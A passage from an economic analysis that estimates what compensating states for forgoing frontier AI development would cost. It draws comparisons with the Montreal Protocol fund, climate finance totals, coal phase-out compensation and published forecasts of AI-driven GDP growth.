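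The rules on eligible costs made it hard for recipients to demand much more than their costs, even though the payers would have been willing to pay far more. Both sides had agreed on what counted as a cost, and outside experts could estimate it, so a government that asked for ten times the price of a new production line would have had to explain why.

### Where the substitutes came from

Companies did not yet have a substitute for every use of CFCs when governments signed the treaty in 1987. The original text required richer countries only to halve their consumption by the end of the century. The parties tightened the limits in 1990 and 1992, as alternatives became available.

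Durwood Zaelke, the president of the Institute for Governance & Sustainable Development, argues in Mint's *Kigali Amendment at 10* that the treaty's binding schedules gave manufacturers a reason to invest in substitutes. Manufacturers could see roughly when the market for the old chemicals would shrink, and a company that developed a good replacement could expect every refrigerator maker in the world to need it eventually.

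The substitutes have not been perfect. HFCs turned out to harm the climate, and some of their own replacements are flammable or work at high pressure, so technicians need training to handle them. The fund still operates partly because it has been paying to replace earlier replacements. But each one has kept food cold, and newer equipment often uses less electricity. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. The fund had by then begun supporting plans to reduce them, and 91 countries now have such plans, at a total cost of $174.5 million, or an average of under $2 million each.

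The threat of trade sanctions, which Barrett credits for much of the participation, probably lowered the price further. The parties have rarely had to carry it out. In November 2025 they suspended trade in HCFCs with North Korea, the first time they had suspended a member's trading rights, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

### Why the United States needed no payment

The United States, the largest producer of CFCs, joined without asking for money. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, explains this in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) using estimates from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The table gives these estimates for the United States alone, in billions of 1985 dollars.

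| | Benefits | Costs | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parties comply with the Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| Only the United States cuts its CFCs | 1,363 | 21 | 1,342 |

Most of the benefits would come from preventing skin cancer deaths over more than a century. Sunstein and Barrett both conclude that the United States would have gained by making the cuts even if no other country had made them. In the minimum-payment formula, it would have given up $21 billion and avoided $1,363 billion of harm, so its minimum payment was zero. The minimum payment would still be zero if the EPA had overestimated the benefits of acting alone by a factor of 60.

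Free riding would also have made little sense. The United States would have gained by leaving the cuts to others only if their cuts alone had given it more than 99% of the $3,575 billion benefit, or all but $21 billion. That was hardly possible while the United States, the largest producer, kept making CFCs.

American consumer prices have roughly tripled since 1985, so the $21 billion is equivalent to more than $60 billion today. This expected cost to one country is over ten times what the Multilateral Fund has approved in its whole history. The fund's $4.5 billion is therefore a small part of the cost of protecting the ozone layer. Richer countries bore most of the rest themselves because they had so much to gain.

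Sunstein contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. On the estimates he uses, Kyoto would have cost the United States $325 billion and brought it $12 billion in benefits, so the minimum payment to the United States would have been $313 billion. Nobody offered close to that much, and the United States never ratified the treaty.

Critics doubt that these calculations explain what governments did. Daniel Magraw, a lawyer who replied to Sunstein, argues that governments have important motives besides their own costs and benefits. The sociologist Reiner Grundmann points out in *Ozone and Climate* (2006) that governments agreed on strict ozone rules while the science was still uncertain, but did much less about climate change, on which scientists largely agreed. He attributes the success on ozone to pressure from leading countries and a public expectation that something would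 happen.

The history gives both sides some support. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays in 1978, nine years before the treaty, which suggests it was willing to act without being paid. The EPA published the final version of its analysis only in 1988, after the treaty was signed, but the White House's Council of Economic Advisers had already concluded that the benefits far exceeded the costs. But Britain and France resisted deep cuts for much of the negotiations, partly to protect their chemical companies, even though they could also expect fewer skin cancers.

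Grundmann and Magraw may well be right about why governments acted. Their objections are much weaker against the claim that the United States gained by acting, which is enough to explain why it needed no compensation. But a fund cannot assume that a government will accept restraint without payment just because an economist finds that it should, since Britain and France apparently had to be persuaded.

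### What a refrigerator ban would have cost

A treaty that banned refrigerators would have been far more expensive. Suppose a factory makes 200,000 refrigerators a year at a profit of $20 each. Converting it to a new chemical might cost $1 million, once. Closing it would cost the owner $4 million a year forever, which has a present value of about $133 million at a discount rate of 3%. That figure excludes the harm to workers who would lose their jobs and families whose food would spoil. The Multilateral Fund's budgets don't measure any of these losses, because its recipients never had to bear them. Adjusting the budgets for inflation or the size of the world economy would therefore not produce a price for giving up frontier AI.

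Frontier AI may have partial substitutes in the existing models and exempted systems that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would still allow. Suppose, for illustration, that these could provide 80% of the $300 billion a year that frontier AI was worth in the earlier example. A fund like the Multilateral Fund could pay for switching to them, but the state would still lose the other $60 billion every year. That is more than 450 times what the Multilateral Fund approves in an average year for all 144 countries together.

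## What the trillions in climate finance measure

An AI fund of sixty billion dollars a year would be small next to the trillions discussed at the United Nations climate talks. Those trillions are a poor benchmark, though, because they mostly measure investment, such as the cost of building wind farms, power lines and flood defences, and much of it should pay for itself. Very little of the money would compensate anyone for giving something up, as an AI fund would.

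*Delivering an integrated climate finance agenda* (Bhattacharya, Songwe and colleagues, 2025) uses four climate finance figures that people often confuse. It was written for the Independent High-Level Expert Group on Climate Finance, which the hosts of the 2024 and 2025 climate summits asked to work out how developing countries could pay for their climate goals. Two of the figures concern *external climate finance*, the public and private money for climate action that reaches developing countries from abroad.

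| Amount a year | What it measures | Year |
|---|---|---|
| $3.2 trillion | Investment and spending that developing countries other than China need, from all sources | 2035 |
| $1.3 trillion | The part of the $3.2 trillion that would have to come from abroad | 2035 |
| At least $300 billion | What governments agreed to mobilise for developing countries, with developed countries taking the lead | 2035 |
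| About $190 billion | External climate finance that developing countries other than China received | 2022 |

Only the $300 billion is a formal goal. Governments agreed on it in Baku in 2024, and private finance can count towards it. The same decision "calls on all actors" to raise the total to $1.3 trillion, a figure the African Group of countries had proposed in 2021. Carbon Brief's *COP30* (2025) describes "calls on" as the weakest form of request in a UN legal text. No particular government has to provide the $1.3 trillion, and the NRDC, an American environmental group, projects that the sources that might count towards it will reach only about $427 billion by 2035.

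### What the $3.2 trillion would buy

Bhattacharya and colleagues divide the $3.2 trillion as follows, in billions of dollars a year.

| Purpose | Need in 2035 | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean energy | 2,050 | Efficiency and electrification (850), power generation (700), grids and storage (350), low-emission fuels and carbon capture (150) |
| Adaptation | 400 | Flood defences, stronger infrastructure, disaster planning |
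| Loss and damage | 350 | Recovery from climate disasters that nobody prevented |
| Natural capital | 350 | Restoring soils, forests, rivers and coasts |
| Just transition | 50 | Help for workers and places that lose from the change |

Almost two-thirds of the money is for clean energy, and most clean energy projects have something to sell. Suppose a foreign pension fund puts $100 million into a solar farm that earns 8% a year. The investment counts as $100 million of external climate finance, but it isn't a gift to the host country, because people there will pay for the electricity and the fund will keep the profit.

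Such projects still need help because borrowing is expensive. Developing countries pay at least two to four times as much to borrow as developed countries do, according to the plan that the summit hosts published in 2025. A solar farm that earns 8% would make money for a company that borrows at 4% but lose money for one that borrows at 12%. A government could make the project viable by guaranteeing the loan, and it might never have to spend anything.

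The $50 billion for a just transition comes closest to compensation for forgone value, since part of it would go to people who lose their jobs when a coal mine closes. It makes up less than 2% of the total, and Bhattacharya and colleagues call it illustrative. Money for loss and damage is also compensation, but it covers harm such as flooding, and a country can ask for it without promising to stop doing anything.

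Developing countries would also pay most of the bill themselves. Bhattacharya and colleagues expect $1.9 trillion of the $3.2 trillion to come from inside these countries, with $1.15 trillion from governments and $750 billion from companies, banks and households. Private investors abroad would provide half of the remaining $1.3 trillion. Multilateral sources would provide another $300 billion, mainly through development banks such as the World Bank, which mostly lend.

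That leaves $350 billion of what Bhattacharya and colleagues call concessional and low-cost finance, meaning money on easier terms than the market offers. It includes $80 billion from individual donor governments and $70 billion from carbon markets, where the buyer gets a credit. About $160 billion would come from newer sources, such as voluntary levies and philanthropy, which provided about $6 billion in 2022. Development banks would lend another $50 billion to $75 billion on easy terms. Even if all of this money were given away, gifts would total at most $425 billion, or 13% of the $3.2 trillion.

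Much of the climate finance would be low-interest loans, which are only partly gifts. Suppose a fund lends a state $100 for 20 years at 1% interest, when the state would otherwise pay 5%. The state saves $4 a year and repays the $100 at the end. At a 5% discount rate, the savings have a present value of about $50, so the loan is worth about half as much as a $100 grant. A state that lost $300 billion a year by not developing frontier AI would need about $600 billion of these loans every year to be no worse off. Loans at market rates would not compensate it, however large they were.

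### What the world spends now

Grants are also a small part of what the world spends on climate. *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), from the research and advisory organisation Climate Policy Initiative, counts $2.0 trillion of climate finance worldwide in 2024. About 7% of it, $134 billion, was grants. Slightly more than half was debt, and the rest was equity, including companies' and households' own money.

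About 85% of the money stayed in the country it came from. The total includes $333 billion of household spending, such as purchases of electric cars. Advanced economies and China received nearly four-fifths of the total. All other developing countries received about $426 billion from domestic and foreign sources combined, compared with the $3.2 trillion a year that the expert group thinks they will need by 2035.

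The total is still rising, but more slowly each year. Abraham and colleagues' preliminary estimate for 2025 is $2.06 trillion, up about 2.5%, after growth of 6% in 2024 and 16% in 2023. Public money crossing borders, the part most like contributions to a treaty fund, fell by 6% in 2024, and the amount going to the least developed countries fell by 24%.

### How good the estimates are

*From headline trillions to actual millions*, by the French research institute I4CE, is the most detailed criticism of the expert group's figures. It reviews the group's previous report, from 2024, which estimated the need at $3.3 trillion. I4CE objects that estimates of climate needs mix total and incremental costs. If a country builds a wind farm for $100 million instead of a gas plant for $70 million, the total cost is $100 million, but the incremental cost is $30 million, or less if the wind farm saves fuel.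 I4CE finds that estimates can differ by orders of magnitude depending on which cost they use, and that some reports combine the two without distinguishing them.

The group took its numbers for energy, adaptation and nature from separate studies with different assumptions, and I4CE considers the data outside energy particularly weak. I4CE would also prefer ranges to single values. The group used one figure for adaptation, for example, although its United Nations source gave two. Other choices, such as whether to include China or the cost of borrowing, can change an estimate tenfold.

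The 2025 report addresses only some of this. It gives a range for what each source of external finance might provide, and the ranges add up to between $770 billion and $1,655 billion, so the $1.3 trillion could be about $500 billion too high. But it still gives a single value for each need and draws on separate studies for energy, adaptation and nature. The $400 billion for adaptation includes an indicative $165 billion for private companies and nothing for building up institutions, which the group did not quantify.

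Bhattacharya and colleagues defend the total mainly by arguing that the investments are worth making. They point out that renewables are now the cheapest source of new power, and they estimate that every dollar spent on adaptation brings at least $10 in economic benefits. They cite estimates that badly managed climate change could reduce world output by up to 30% by 2100 if temperatures rose by 3°C. They think the money exists, since institutional investors hold more than $150 trillion, but that developing countries have too few projects these investors would accept.

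This argument is weakest on foreign private investors, who would have to provide more than 15 times as much as they did in 2022. Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, has called the idea that billions in public money will attract trillions in private money "a fantasy". I4CE accepts that the estimates, despite their faults, helped governments agree on the scale of the problem, and treats them as broad indications of it, which seems fair. But a stronger case that these investments pay for themselves makes the $3.2 trillion less comparable to a payment to give up something valuable.

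Governments also disagree about what to count. China wants to exclude purely commercial investment from the $1.3 trillion, while many developed countries want to rely more on private finance. Egypt proposed that developed countries commit at least $150 billion a year of cheap public money by 2028, mostly as grants. Sarah Colenbrander of ODI, a British think tank, warns that donors could replace grants with loans, and cheap loans with loans at market rates. They could then report more climate finance at little extra cost to their taxpayers.

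### The outcome in Antalya

At COP31, the climate summit in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, governments agreed on a programme of workshops and reports about climate finance for 2027 and 2028, but not on any new sum or fund, according to Libnanews' *COP31*. *Climate finance work programme successfully secured over 2027-2028* (Palmuu, 2026), written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group, reports that developed countries at first refused to discuss a draft.

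The COP31 summit ended without an overall political agreement, mainly because of a dispute over fossil fuels. It also left a proposed $120 billion adaptation target undecided, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) reports that many developing countries would have accepted the agreement despite its weakness on finance.

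Countries can apply for much less than the estimates of what they need. Hürriyet Daily News reports that, by the time of the summit, 119 developing countries had sent the UN's Loss and Damage Fund 176 requests for a total of about $2.8 billion. That is less than 1% of the $350 billion a year that the expert group estimates for loss and damage in 2035. Countries may have asked for so little because they did not expect the fund to have more.

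The aid budgets that pay for many of the grants are shrinking. Development aid fell by 23.3% in 2025, the largest fall on record, according to NRDC's *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026, Where Do We Stand* (2026). The United States accounted for 70% of the fall. Many other donors have tried to protect their climate spending, but NRDC cites a projection that aid will fall another 6.9% in 2026.

### Paying for the end of coal

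One climate estimate does include payment for forgone value. *The Great Carbon Arbitrage*, an International Monetary Fund working paper (Adrian, Bolton and Kleinnijenhuis, 2022), estimates what the world would gain by phasing out coal and compensating the companies that mine it. The idea comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that the victims of pollution can gain by paying the polluter to stop.

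Adrian and colleagues first estimate how much carbon dioxide would stay out of the atmosphere. They use data on individual mines to project coal production until 2100 under current policies, then subtract what the mines would produce if a phase-out began in 2024, on a path that brings the world to net zero emissions by 2050. The difference is about 1,425 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. They value each tonne at $80, a deliberately low estimate of the damage it does. From this benefit they subtract the cost of ending coal, which has a present value of about $29 trillion:

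1,425 billion tonnes × $80 − $29 trillion = $85 trillion

(The paper's introduction puts the benefit at over $104 trillion, but the multiplication gives $114 trillion, which is also what a net gain of $85 trillion requires.)

The size of the net gain depends heavily on the value of a tonne. At $168 a tonne, the gain would be $211 trillion. But the phase-out would be worthwhile at any value above about $20 a tonne ($29 trillion divided by 1,425 billion tonnes), so the conclusion that it is worthwhile is much more certain than the size of the gain.

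The $29 trillion consists of the earnings that coal companies would lose and the cost of building enough wind and solar power to replace the coal. The lost earnings are probably by far the smaller part. The world mined about 6.4 billion tonnes of coal in 2020, according to the data in Adrian and colleagues. If, for illustration, the owners made a profit of $10 a tonne, they would lose $64 billion a year. At a discount rate of 3%, that loss has a present value of $2.1 trillion, even if the mines would otherwise have operated forever. That is 7% of the $29 trillion, and a profit of $30 a tonne would raise it to 22%.

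Most of the money would pay for equipment that produces electricity to sell. Adrian and colleagues therefore expect private investors to provide about 90% of it once governments take on some of the risk. *The Great Carbon Arbitrage*, the three economists' summary for the Stanford research institute SIEPR, puts the amount governments would need to provide at $50 billion to $200 billion a year, or $2.9 trillion in all. The estimate leaves out compensation for miners and other workers, which Adrian, Bolton and Kleinnijenhuis expect in *A Coasian Bargain* to be small compared with the gains.

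On these figures, most countries would need no compensation from abroad, because avoiding the damage would be worth more to them than the coal. Their minimum payment under the minimum-payment formula is therefore zero. Some countries, mostly developing ones, would need small transfers, and rich countries would gain by paying them.

Governments have nonetheless failed to agree on a phase-out. Adrian and colleagues find this astonishing, and suggest that governments may not know how large the benefits are. Free riding seems at least as likely an explanation. Their comparison of a world with an agreement to one without shows that a coalition would be profitable in Carraro and Siniscalco's sense, but not that it would be stable, because a country might do better still by burning its own coal while the others stopped.

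The companies that closed last might also want more money, because coal would become scarcer and its price would rise as mines closed, so each remaining mine would give up more by closing. Adrian and colleagues leave this effect out for simplicity and doubt it would reduce the gain by much. It could matter more for AI, because the last state still developing it would have no competitors.

### What has changed since 2022

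In the first version of their paper, from June 2022, the three economists estimated a net gain of $78 trillion. In the November version, they raised it to $85 trillion because they valued each tonne of carbon dioxide at $80 instead of $75. Their estimate of the cost stayed at $29 trillion.

Two of them then asked who should pay whom. Bolton, Kleinnijenhuis and Zettelmeyer (2024), in *The economic case for climate finance at scale*, argue that rich countries should finance renewables in developing countries on the explicit condition that these countries stop using coal. They also want enough grants to pay for closing coal plants and supporting the towns around them. Their models are the Just Energy Transition Partnerships, in which richer countries have promised money to South Africa, Indonesia and Vietnam. They think these agreements need more money, stricter conditions on ending coal use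 and better supervision.

*Compensating affected parties necessary for rapid coal phase-out* adds up the compensation in countries' actual plans to end coal and finds a total of just over $200 billion (range $163 billion to $258 billion). About half comes from international schemes, mainly the partnerships and a European Union fund. Most of the money goes to governments and companies, and little goes directly to workers. Countries with more ambitious plans pay more.

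This $200 billion, less than 1% of the $29 trillion, covers only compensation in the countries that have promised to give up coal. The $29 trillion is for the whole world and includes all the wind and solar power needed to replace coal. The $200 billion also excludes China and India, the two largest coal users. If these two countries received similar compensation for a phase-out in line with the Paris climate targets, the payments could exceed all current international climate finance.

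### From coal to AI

The coal calculation suggests a way to price restraint on AI, by adding what the owners lose to what everyone else loses and comparing the sum with the harm avoided. But its dollar figures are of little use for AI, because coal users, like refrigerator makers, have a substitute. Once somebody has paid for the wind farms, only the mines' owners and workers still need compensation.

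Users of AI would fare worse. Suppose a company sells an AI service for $100 million a year, at a cost of $80 million, and its customers would have been willing to pay up to $250 million. If a treaty bans the service and nothing can replace it, the owners lose $20 million and the customers lose $150 million, so the country loses $170 million, more than eight times the profit. A fund that bought out only the developers, as Adrian and colleagues would buy out the coal companies, would leave most of the loss uncompensated.

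It would also be harder to show that paying states not to develop frontier AI was good value. Anyone who doubts the $80 can use a different value per tonne of carbon dioxide and see whether ending coal is still worth $29 trillion. Nobody measures the danger from AI in comparable units, so two governments could accept the same estimate of the cost and still disagree about whether to pay it.

The climate goal of $300 billion a year might still tempt negotiators, since it happens to equal the value of frontier AI in the earlier example of a 1% rise in American income. They could announce a fund of that size for states that accept restraint, and provide most of it as loans for power stations and for data centres that run permitted models. Under the accounting rules of climate finance, that would fulfil their promise. But a state that expected $300 billion a year from frontier AI would probably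 refuse, because it would have to repay the loans.

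## The income a state would forgo

The earlier figure of $300 billion a year was based on the assumption that frontier AI would raise American income by 1%. Economists' estimates of AI's effect range from about a 1% rise in income over ten years to nearly a quadrupling over twenty. Most of these estimates cover AI as a whole, including models that companies already use. A state that agreed not to develop frontier AI would keep those models, so the estimates usually overstate what it would lose.

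The dollar amounts below assume a GDP of $30 trillion for the United States, $20 trillion for China and $2 trillion for a middle-sized economy such as Spain. These figures are rounded, and they use market exchange rates because a fund would pay in dollars. The Washington Examiner puts American GDP at about $87,000 per person, which comes to roughly $30 trillion for 340 million people.

### Estimates of one or two percent

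The best-known low estimate is Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, multiplies two numbers:

gain in productivity = share of the economy's work that AI affects × average cost saving on that work

If AI made 5% of the economy's work 13% cheaper, for example, productivity would rise by 0.65%. Acemoglu himself estimates a rise of at most 0.66% over ten years in *total factor productivity*, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. GDP would rise more, by 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, partly because companies invest more when their investments become more productive. Acemoglu thought even these figures might be too high. The early experiments had tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn, and he expected smaller savings on tasks where success depends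 on context and is hard to measure.

Some later forecasts are only slightly higher, although AI models have improved a great deal since 2024. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which makes forecasts for the US Congress, projected that AI would add 0.1 percentage points to annual growth in total factor productivity, as Third Way's *How will AI impact the federal budget* reports. That would raise productivity by about 1% over ten years.

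Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, estimates that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035, nearly 3% by 2055 and 3.7% by 2075. His work is part of the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting project at the University of Pennsylvania. His estimate is low because he expects small savings that arrive slowly, even though he thinks AI could substantially affect 40% of the economy. By Acemoglu's formula, a gain of 1.5% from 40% of the economy means an average saving of less than 4% by 2035. In his projection, growth returns almost to its old rate once most companies have adopted AI. Delaying AI would therefore cost relatively little, because it would postpone a nearly one-time rise in GDP and barely affect long-run growth.

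### Estimates of four percent and more

Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, apply Acemoglu's method to each sector of the economy separately. Their first estimate, in *Miracle or myth* (2024), was that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to American total factor productivity growth, roughly four to nine times as much as Acemoglu found. Because the methods are so similar, most of the difference must come from the figures used for how much work AI affects, how much it saves and how quickly companies adopt it.

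A year later, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) extended the OECD economists' estimate to other large rich countries. It projects that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker in countries such as the United States and Britain. If employment stayed the same, GDP after ten years would be 4% to 14% higher than it would be without AI. The gains in several other G7 countries are up to 50% smaller, because finance and information technology make up less of their economies and their companies may adopt AI more slowly.

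*The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper, uses a model of the world economy. It assumes that a region's gain from AI depends on how much of its work AI can do, how well prepared it is, and whether it can get the necessary data and technology. In the paper's optimistic scenario, AI raises world GDP by nearly 4% over ten years, according to a summary by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute. That scenario assumes no restrictions on AI technology in any region, so it describes the world without a treaty. The effect on growth in advanced economies could be more than twice that in low-income countries.

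Some well-known forecasts are higher still. Walsh's *A new look at the economics of AI* contrasts Acemoglu's estimate with those of Goldman Sachs, which predicted a 7% rise in world GDP over ten years, and the consulting firm McKinsey, which predicted gains of $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year. McKinsey's total also covers older kinds of AI and data analysis, which a treaty on frontier AI would not restrict.

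### If AI replaces workers and researchers

Estimates become far larger when economists assume that AI can eventually do nearly all work, including research. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models how this might happen. Investment in chips and research gives AI developers more computing power, which allows AI to do a larger share of the economy's tasks. The extra output then pays for more chips and research. While AI takes over these tasks in the model, the world economy grows 2 to 20 times as fast as its usual 3% a year. Even at 6% annual growth, GDP after ten years would be 33% higher than at 3%.

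GATE produces such rapid growth partly because it assumes that AI can do any task once there is enough computing power. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, so automating all their work would be enormously valuable. The model also assumes that software can replace people in physical jobs without robots. But it leaves out any progress that AI might bring to other technologies, which would make growth faster. Epoch AI advises against treating the results as precise predictions.

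*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, is more useful for estimating the cost of restraint because it compares two kinds of AI. In *Tool World*, AI helps people work and do research but never replaces them. In *Agent World*, AI systems can also work and do research on their own, and companies can run as many copies as they have chips for. Sytsma simulated the years from 2025 to 2045 a thousand times, each time drawing values for the uncertain assumptions at random from wide ranges.

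| | Average growth a year | Median growth a year | Average GDP in 2045, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World grows faster mainly because it is not short of workers and researchers. The gains are small where AI systems make up less than a quarter of researchers, and very large only where AI does at least 90% of the research. The most important assumption is how many AI workers a given amount of computing power can support. Sytsma varies this number a thousandfold and calls it highly speculative. He also assumes that AI is safe and that moving to the new economy causes no serious disruption.

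The next table converts one estimate of each size into an annual dollar amount ten years from now, based on the current size of each economy. It assumes that China and the middle-sized economy would have half the percentage gain of the United States. That ratio is the low end of what the OECD economists found for other G7 countries, and it may be too low for China, which has its own frontier developers.

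| Estimate | Rise in American GDP | United States | China | Middle-sized economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 1.1–1.6% | $330–480 billion | $110–160 billion | $11–16 billion |
| Filippucci and colleagues | 4–14% | $1.2–4.1 trillion | $0.4–1.4 trillion | $40–140 billion |
| Sytsma, Agent World | 31–47% | $9–14 trillion | $3–5 trillion | $310–470 billion |

The last row probably overstates the gain after ten years, because it applies the average growth rate for 2025–2045 to the first decade even though most of the acceleration comes later. But the highest American figure is more than 40 times the lowest, and no plausible correction would bring the last row near the first.

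### What existing models would still provide

The low and middling estimates mostly measure gains from AI that already exists. Acemoglu and the OECD economists took their figures for cost savings from experiments in which people used the models of the time. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) explains that a similar estimate by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel relies on a list of tasks that GPT-4, a 2023 model, could do with the help of other software. A state that stopped developing frontier AI now would keep much better models than GPT-4, so it would still get most of the gain in these estimates as companies learned to use those models.

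One could estimate the forgone value by testing which tasks in an economy the permitted models can do more cheaply than people. The state would lose the value of the remaining tasks that future models could do, plus any further savings on the tasks that existing models already do.

Prices offer another rough way to estimate the loss from a freeze. Suppose an accounting firm would pay up to $100 a month for the newest model and $85 for last year's. The improvement is worth $15 a month to the firm, so a one-year freeze would cost it 15% of the newest model's value. However, this method would miss the value of a model that could do something new, such as run a laboratory.

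*GATE* offers a more direct method, because its users can cap the size of training runs. Running the model with and without the draft treaty's cap would show how much the cap reduces output. The estimate would be only as reliable as GATE's assumptions. For example, the model treats all improvements in algorithms as savings in computing power, so it would miss a new method that let AI do previously impossible tasks.

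If existing models can provide 80% of the gain, as in the earlier example, restraint would cost the United States $65 billion to $95 billion a year on Acemoglu's estimate and $240 billion to $830 billion on the OECD economists' figures. The 80% is a guess, but the share is probably not much lower, because the estimates are based on what existing models can do.

This correction hardly changes the largest estimates, because a larger share of the gain in higher estimates usually comes from AI that nobody has built yet. In Sytsma's simulations, tools raise GDP by an average of 3% by 2045 and agents raise it by 268%, so a state limited to tools would lose about 99% of the gain. Tool World differs slightly from restraint because developers there keep improving their tools, but a treaty that stopped those improvements too would cost the state at most another 3% of GDP.

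Sytsma also calculates that safety or other benefits would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP, or $36 trillion to $84 trillion for the United States, to justify staying in Tool World until 2045. These are present values at a discount rate of 8%, much higher than the 3% used earlier. The low end is for a government that strongly dislikes risk and so gives little weight to the few simulations with very fast growth. If the faster growth continued after 2045, the range would rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP.

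He puts the value of reaching self-copying agents one year sooner at about 0.6 times GDP, again at 8%. By that estimate, a one-year delay would cost the United States $18 trillion. But his formula moves the economy's whole path forward by a year, including the growth that would have happened anyway. By the same method, an economy that grew by 1.8% a year without any AI would gain nearly 0.2 times GDP from being moved forward a year. Subtracting this leaves about 0.4 times GDP, or $12 trillion, which is still 40 times the cost of delaying a level effect of 1% for a year.

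Surveys give a figure between these extremes. Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public what they expected, both overall and in three scenarios for AI in 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all programming jobs that take five days.
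- In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and can finish years of research in months or even days.

A state that agreed in late 2026 not to develop frontier AI would keep models at least roughly as good as those in the slow scenario, so it would be paid for giving up its chance of the other two scenarios.

The median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with typical official and private forecasts of 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. In the rapid scenario, economists expected 3.5%. After ten years at 3.5% instead of 2.5%, American GDP would be about 10% higher, a gain of $3.1 trillion a year.

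Economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gave the rapid scenario only a 14% chance. A government that accepted that probability would value its chance of the extra income at about $430 billion a year. This is probably too low, because it leaves out the extra growth in the moderate scenario, which economists gave a 47% chance. The 2.5% also includes some growth from the faster scenarios, so the gap between rapid progress and restraint should be more than one percentage point.

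The table summarizes these calculations. As before, the figures are annual amounts ten years from now, and those for China and the middle-sized economy assume half the American percentage gain.

| Basis for the forgone value | United States | China | Middle-sized economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the gain in Acemoglu | $65–95 billion | $22–32 billion | $2–3 billion |
| 20% of the gain in Filippucci and colleagues | $240–830 billion | $80–280 billion | $8–28 billion |
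| Economists' rapid scenario instead of expected growth, if it happens | $3.1 trillion | $1.0 trillion | $100 billion |
| Agent World instead of Tool World in Sytsma | $9–13 trillion | $3–4 trillion | $290–440 billion |

Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about the long-run economy mostly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to it, and less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive. Better forecasts of AI progress would therefore not settle which row is right. Two governments could agree on which models a treaty would prevent and still disagree by trillions of dollars about what those models would be worth.

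### Builders, buyers and suppliers

A country can benefit from AI without developing any. Suppose Spanish companies would gain $30 billion a year from new foreign AI services and pay $10 billion for them, while Spain's own developers would make a profit of $1 billion. If only Spain stopped developing frontier AI, it would lose about $1 billion a year, because its companies could still buy from abroad. If every country stopped, Spain would also lose the $20 billion net gain from imports, for a total of $21 billion a year.

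Whether a fund would have to pay Spain for the gain from imported models depends on what other states would do if Spain refused to join. If the United States and China would stop anyway, Spain could not import their new models even if it refused. Refusing would gain it only the value of what it could build itself, so its minimum payment might be close to $1 billion. Spain would still lose the other $20 billion whether or not it signed, and might campaign against the treaty for that reason.

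A state could claim more compensation if its refusal would make the agreement collapse. If China's refusal did so, Chinese companies would get new models from Chinese developers, and perhaps some from American ones. China would give up both by signing, although American export restrictions make access to the American models doubtful.

The country that sells AI to others has the most to lose. In the example, the $10 billion that Spanish companies pay would be mostly American income, and estimates based only on productivity within the United States would leave it out. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) reports on an IMF workshop where economists and AI experts expected advanced economies to get a disproportionate share of the gains, particularly the United States, because the main AI providers are there. Assuming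 that other countries gain half as much may therefore overstate the gains for some of them.

Poor countries would probably lose little as buyers of new models too, at least until they have the electricity, skills and internet connections to use them. The World Bank (2026) warns that economies without the necessary infrastructure and institutions may be left behind by AI.

Taiwan and other equipment suppliers would lose sales both within and outside the agreement. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) finds that demand for AI is already lifting growth in countries in the global technology supply chain. A treaty that let companies run existing models would preserve some of this demand but remove the need for ever larger training clusters.

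Governments may care most about the part of the gain that reaches their own budgets. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) describes a scenario in which American productivity grows by 2.5% a year for five years, compared with 1.8% over the past decade. If employment stayed high, the federal deficit in 2035 would be 3.7% of GDP instead of 6.2%. In today's economy that difference is worth $750 billion a year. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* gives a very preliminary estimate of the budget gain of $400 billion over ten years, or $40 billion a year. Both figures cover all AI, not just frontier AI. A finance minister might accept a payment that covered the lost taxes, even though companies and households would lose more.

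### The evidence so far

The world economy has grown more slowly than the largest estimates would suggest. GATE's default settings projected growth of 23% in 2027, according to the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Nukta's *Middle East war offsets AI gains as IMF sees slower global growth* reports that the IMF expects only 3.0% in 2026, down from an average of 3.5% in the previous two years. The war explains part of the slowdown, but not a gap of 20 percentage points. Sytsma's simulations are harder to test, because most show little difference between the two worlds for the first ten years.

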